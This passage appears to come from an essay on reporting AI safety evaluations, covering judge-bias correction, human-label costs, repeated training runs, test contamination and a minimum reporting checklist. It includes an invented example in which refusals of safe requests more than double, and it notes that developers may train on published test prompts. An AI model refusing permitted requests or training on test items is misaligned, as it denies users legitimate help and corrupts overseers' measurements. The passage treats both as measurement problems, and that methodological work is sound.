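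The table in Hu and colleagues' paper shows why the verdict on every prompt is worth publishing. For ordinary DPO, it lists the same average MMLU score (41.45%) and the same spread (12.55%) for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so one of these entries may be a copying error. The error, if there is one, would affect a conclusion, because the paper uses the Mistral figure as its example of DPO making a model less capable. A reader who had the individual answers could check the figures in minutes.

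Papers could also copy the dated list of changes in OpenAI's card. An entry from September says that a faulty setup had affected the HealthBench results for Astra and that OpenAI had replaced them.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a paper's abstract contains the sentence "Harmlessness improved by 12%." All the figures in this fuller version are invented:

> We estimated the rate of harmful responses to English red-teaming requests, with one response per request, a temperature of 0.7 and no system prompt. The baseline is the same model before preference training. Combining human labels on 400 responses per model with a judge's verdicts on 2,000, we estimate that the rate fell from 24% before training to 18% after, a drop of 6 points (95% interval 1.5 to 10.5). The interval covers the choice of requests, responses and human labels, but not variation between training runs. In two further runs,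 the judge's rate was within 1 point of the first run's. People found severe harm in 12 of the 400 responses from each model. On 500 safe requests, refusals rose from 4% to 9% (interval for the rise 2 to 8 points), and the new model won 48% of helpfulness comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. The judge recognised 92% of the old model's harmless responses and 79% of its harmful ones, compared with 95% and 67% for the new model. Its uncorrected harmful-response rates were 25% for the old model and 16% for the new one. A second judge, from another company and not used in training, gave 23% and 17%. On 500 requests from an unrelated collection, the first judge's uncorrected rate fell from 22% to 17%. The appendix contains both judges' instructions and every verdict.

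The original 12% was the relative rise in responses that the judge labeled harmless, from 75% to 84%. That is a gain of 9 points, but 3 of those points arose because the judge missed more of the new model's harmful responses than of the old model's. The usual confidence interval for the uncorrected gain would have been 6.5 to 11.5 points, which excludes the corrected estimate of 6.

The fuller version also changes the practical conclusion. The measured improvement was entirely in less severe harms, but there were so few severe cases that a real rise or fall of about 2 points could have gone unnoticed. Refusals of safe requests more than doubled. A developer of a children's tutor might accept that trade-off, while a medical publisher might not.

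An abstract is too short for all this, but it can include one sentence such as "Harmful responses to red-teaming requests fell from 24% to 18% (95% interval for the fall 1.5 to 10.5 points), while refusals of safe requests rose from 4% to 9%."

### Are human labels too expensive?

The example needs 800 human labels. At two minutes each, they take about 27 hours, or twice that if two people label every response. Some subjects, such as biological weapons, need specialists, and the material can be distressing. Anthropic requires the platforms that supply its workers to follow standards for worker wellbeing, and doing the same adds to the cost.

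Lee and colleagues give a special case that needs fewer labels, about 200 for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge correctly passes 90% of good responses and correctly rejects 70% of bad ones, and it passes 30% of all responses. It would pass 30% even if every response were bad, so the corrected share of good responses is zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of all responses, an interval 10 points wide would take about 540 labels, split evenly between good and bad responses.

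The number of labels can instead depend on the size of the claimed gain. For a fall as large as the one in Zhao and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 model, from 30.4% to 8.4%, 100 labels per version would give an interval of about 11 to 33 points and take one person less than seven hours. Confirming a fall from 2% to 1% takes thousands of labels. Authors who can't collect that many can still publish the judge's result if they say it came from the judge.

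### Can small groups afford repeated training?

Repeating the training run matters most for claims about a method. A group that can afford only one run can still claim that its new model is safer than the old one, and leave it to others to show that the method works in general.

Further runs may also take less time than the first. Hu and colleagues found that building their preference data was the slowest part of the work, and a repeated run can reuse it. Runs that reuse the data capture variation from the training seed but not from the data, and a new set of generated responses might lead to a different model. A group can also repeat training only for its smallest model and report the spread as a rough guide to the spread for larger ones.

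### Do published tests lose their value?

Developers may train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident, and published tests become too easy as models improve. OpenAI introduced its harder conversations because its earlier tests no longer separated its models well. Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations for the 5.1 card. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful.

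Private tests avoid some of this, but outsiders can't check them. A practical compromise is to report the gain on one public set and one private set, with enough detail for readers to judge the private one, including where the prompts came from, how many there are in each category, and a few examples. If the gain is much larger on the public set, the model may have been trained on it, though a difference in difficulty could have the same effect.

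Changing a test also breaks the comparison with older scores, so the baseline must be run again each time. A company that still has the old model can do this easily, but it has to do it often. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Outside researchers may lose access to a model when a company withdraws it, so they should save its responses as well as its scores. A new judge can then grade the old responses, although nobody can test the old model on new prompts.

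### A minimum version

A small group with one training run and a day for reading could do the following:

- Test both models on the same 300 harmful requests and 250 safe ones, with at least 100 of the harmful requests from a source unrelated to the training data.
- Report how many harmful requests got a harmful response from both models, only the old one, only the new one, and neither. Do the same for refusals of safe requests.
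- Name the judge, publish its instructions, and run a second judge from another company on the same responses.
- Draw 100 random responses to harmful requests from each model, mix them, hide which model wrote each one, and have a person label them for harm and severity. Publish the judge's right and wrong verdicts separately for each model.
- State that the result comes from one training run, and limit the claim to that model.

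Paired counts from 300 requests are enough to detect a moderate fall in the judge's harmful-response rate, but 100 human labels per model can be used to confirm only a large one. If the rate in the human labels fell from 20% to 10%, the margin of error on that fall would be about 10 points either way.
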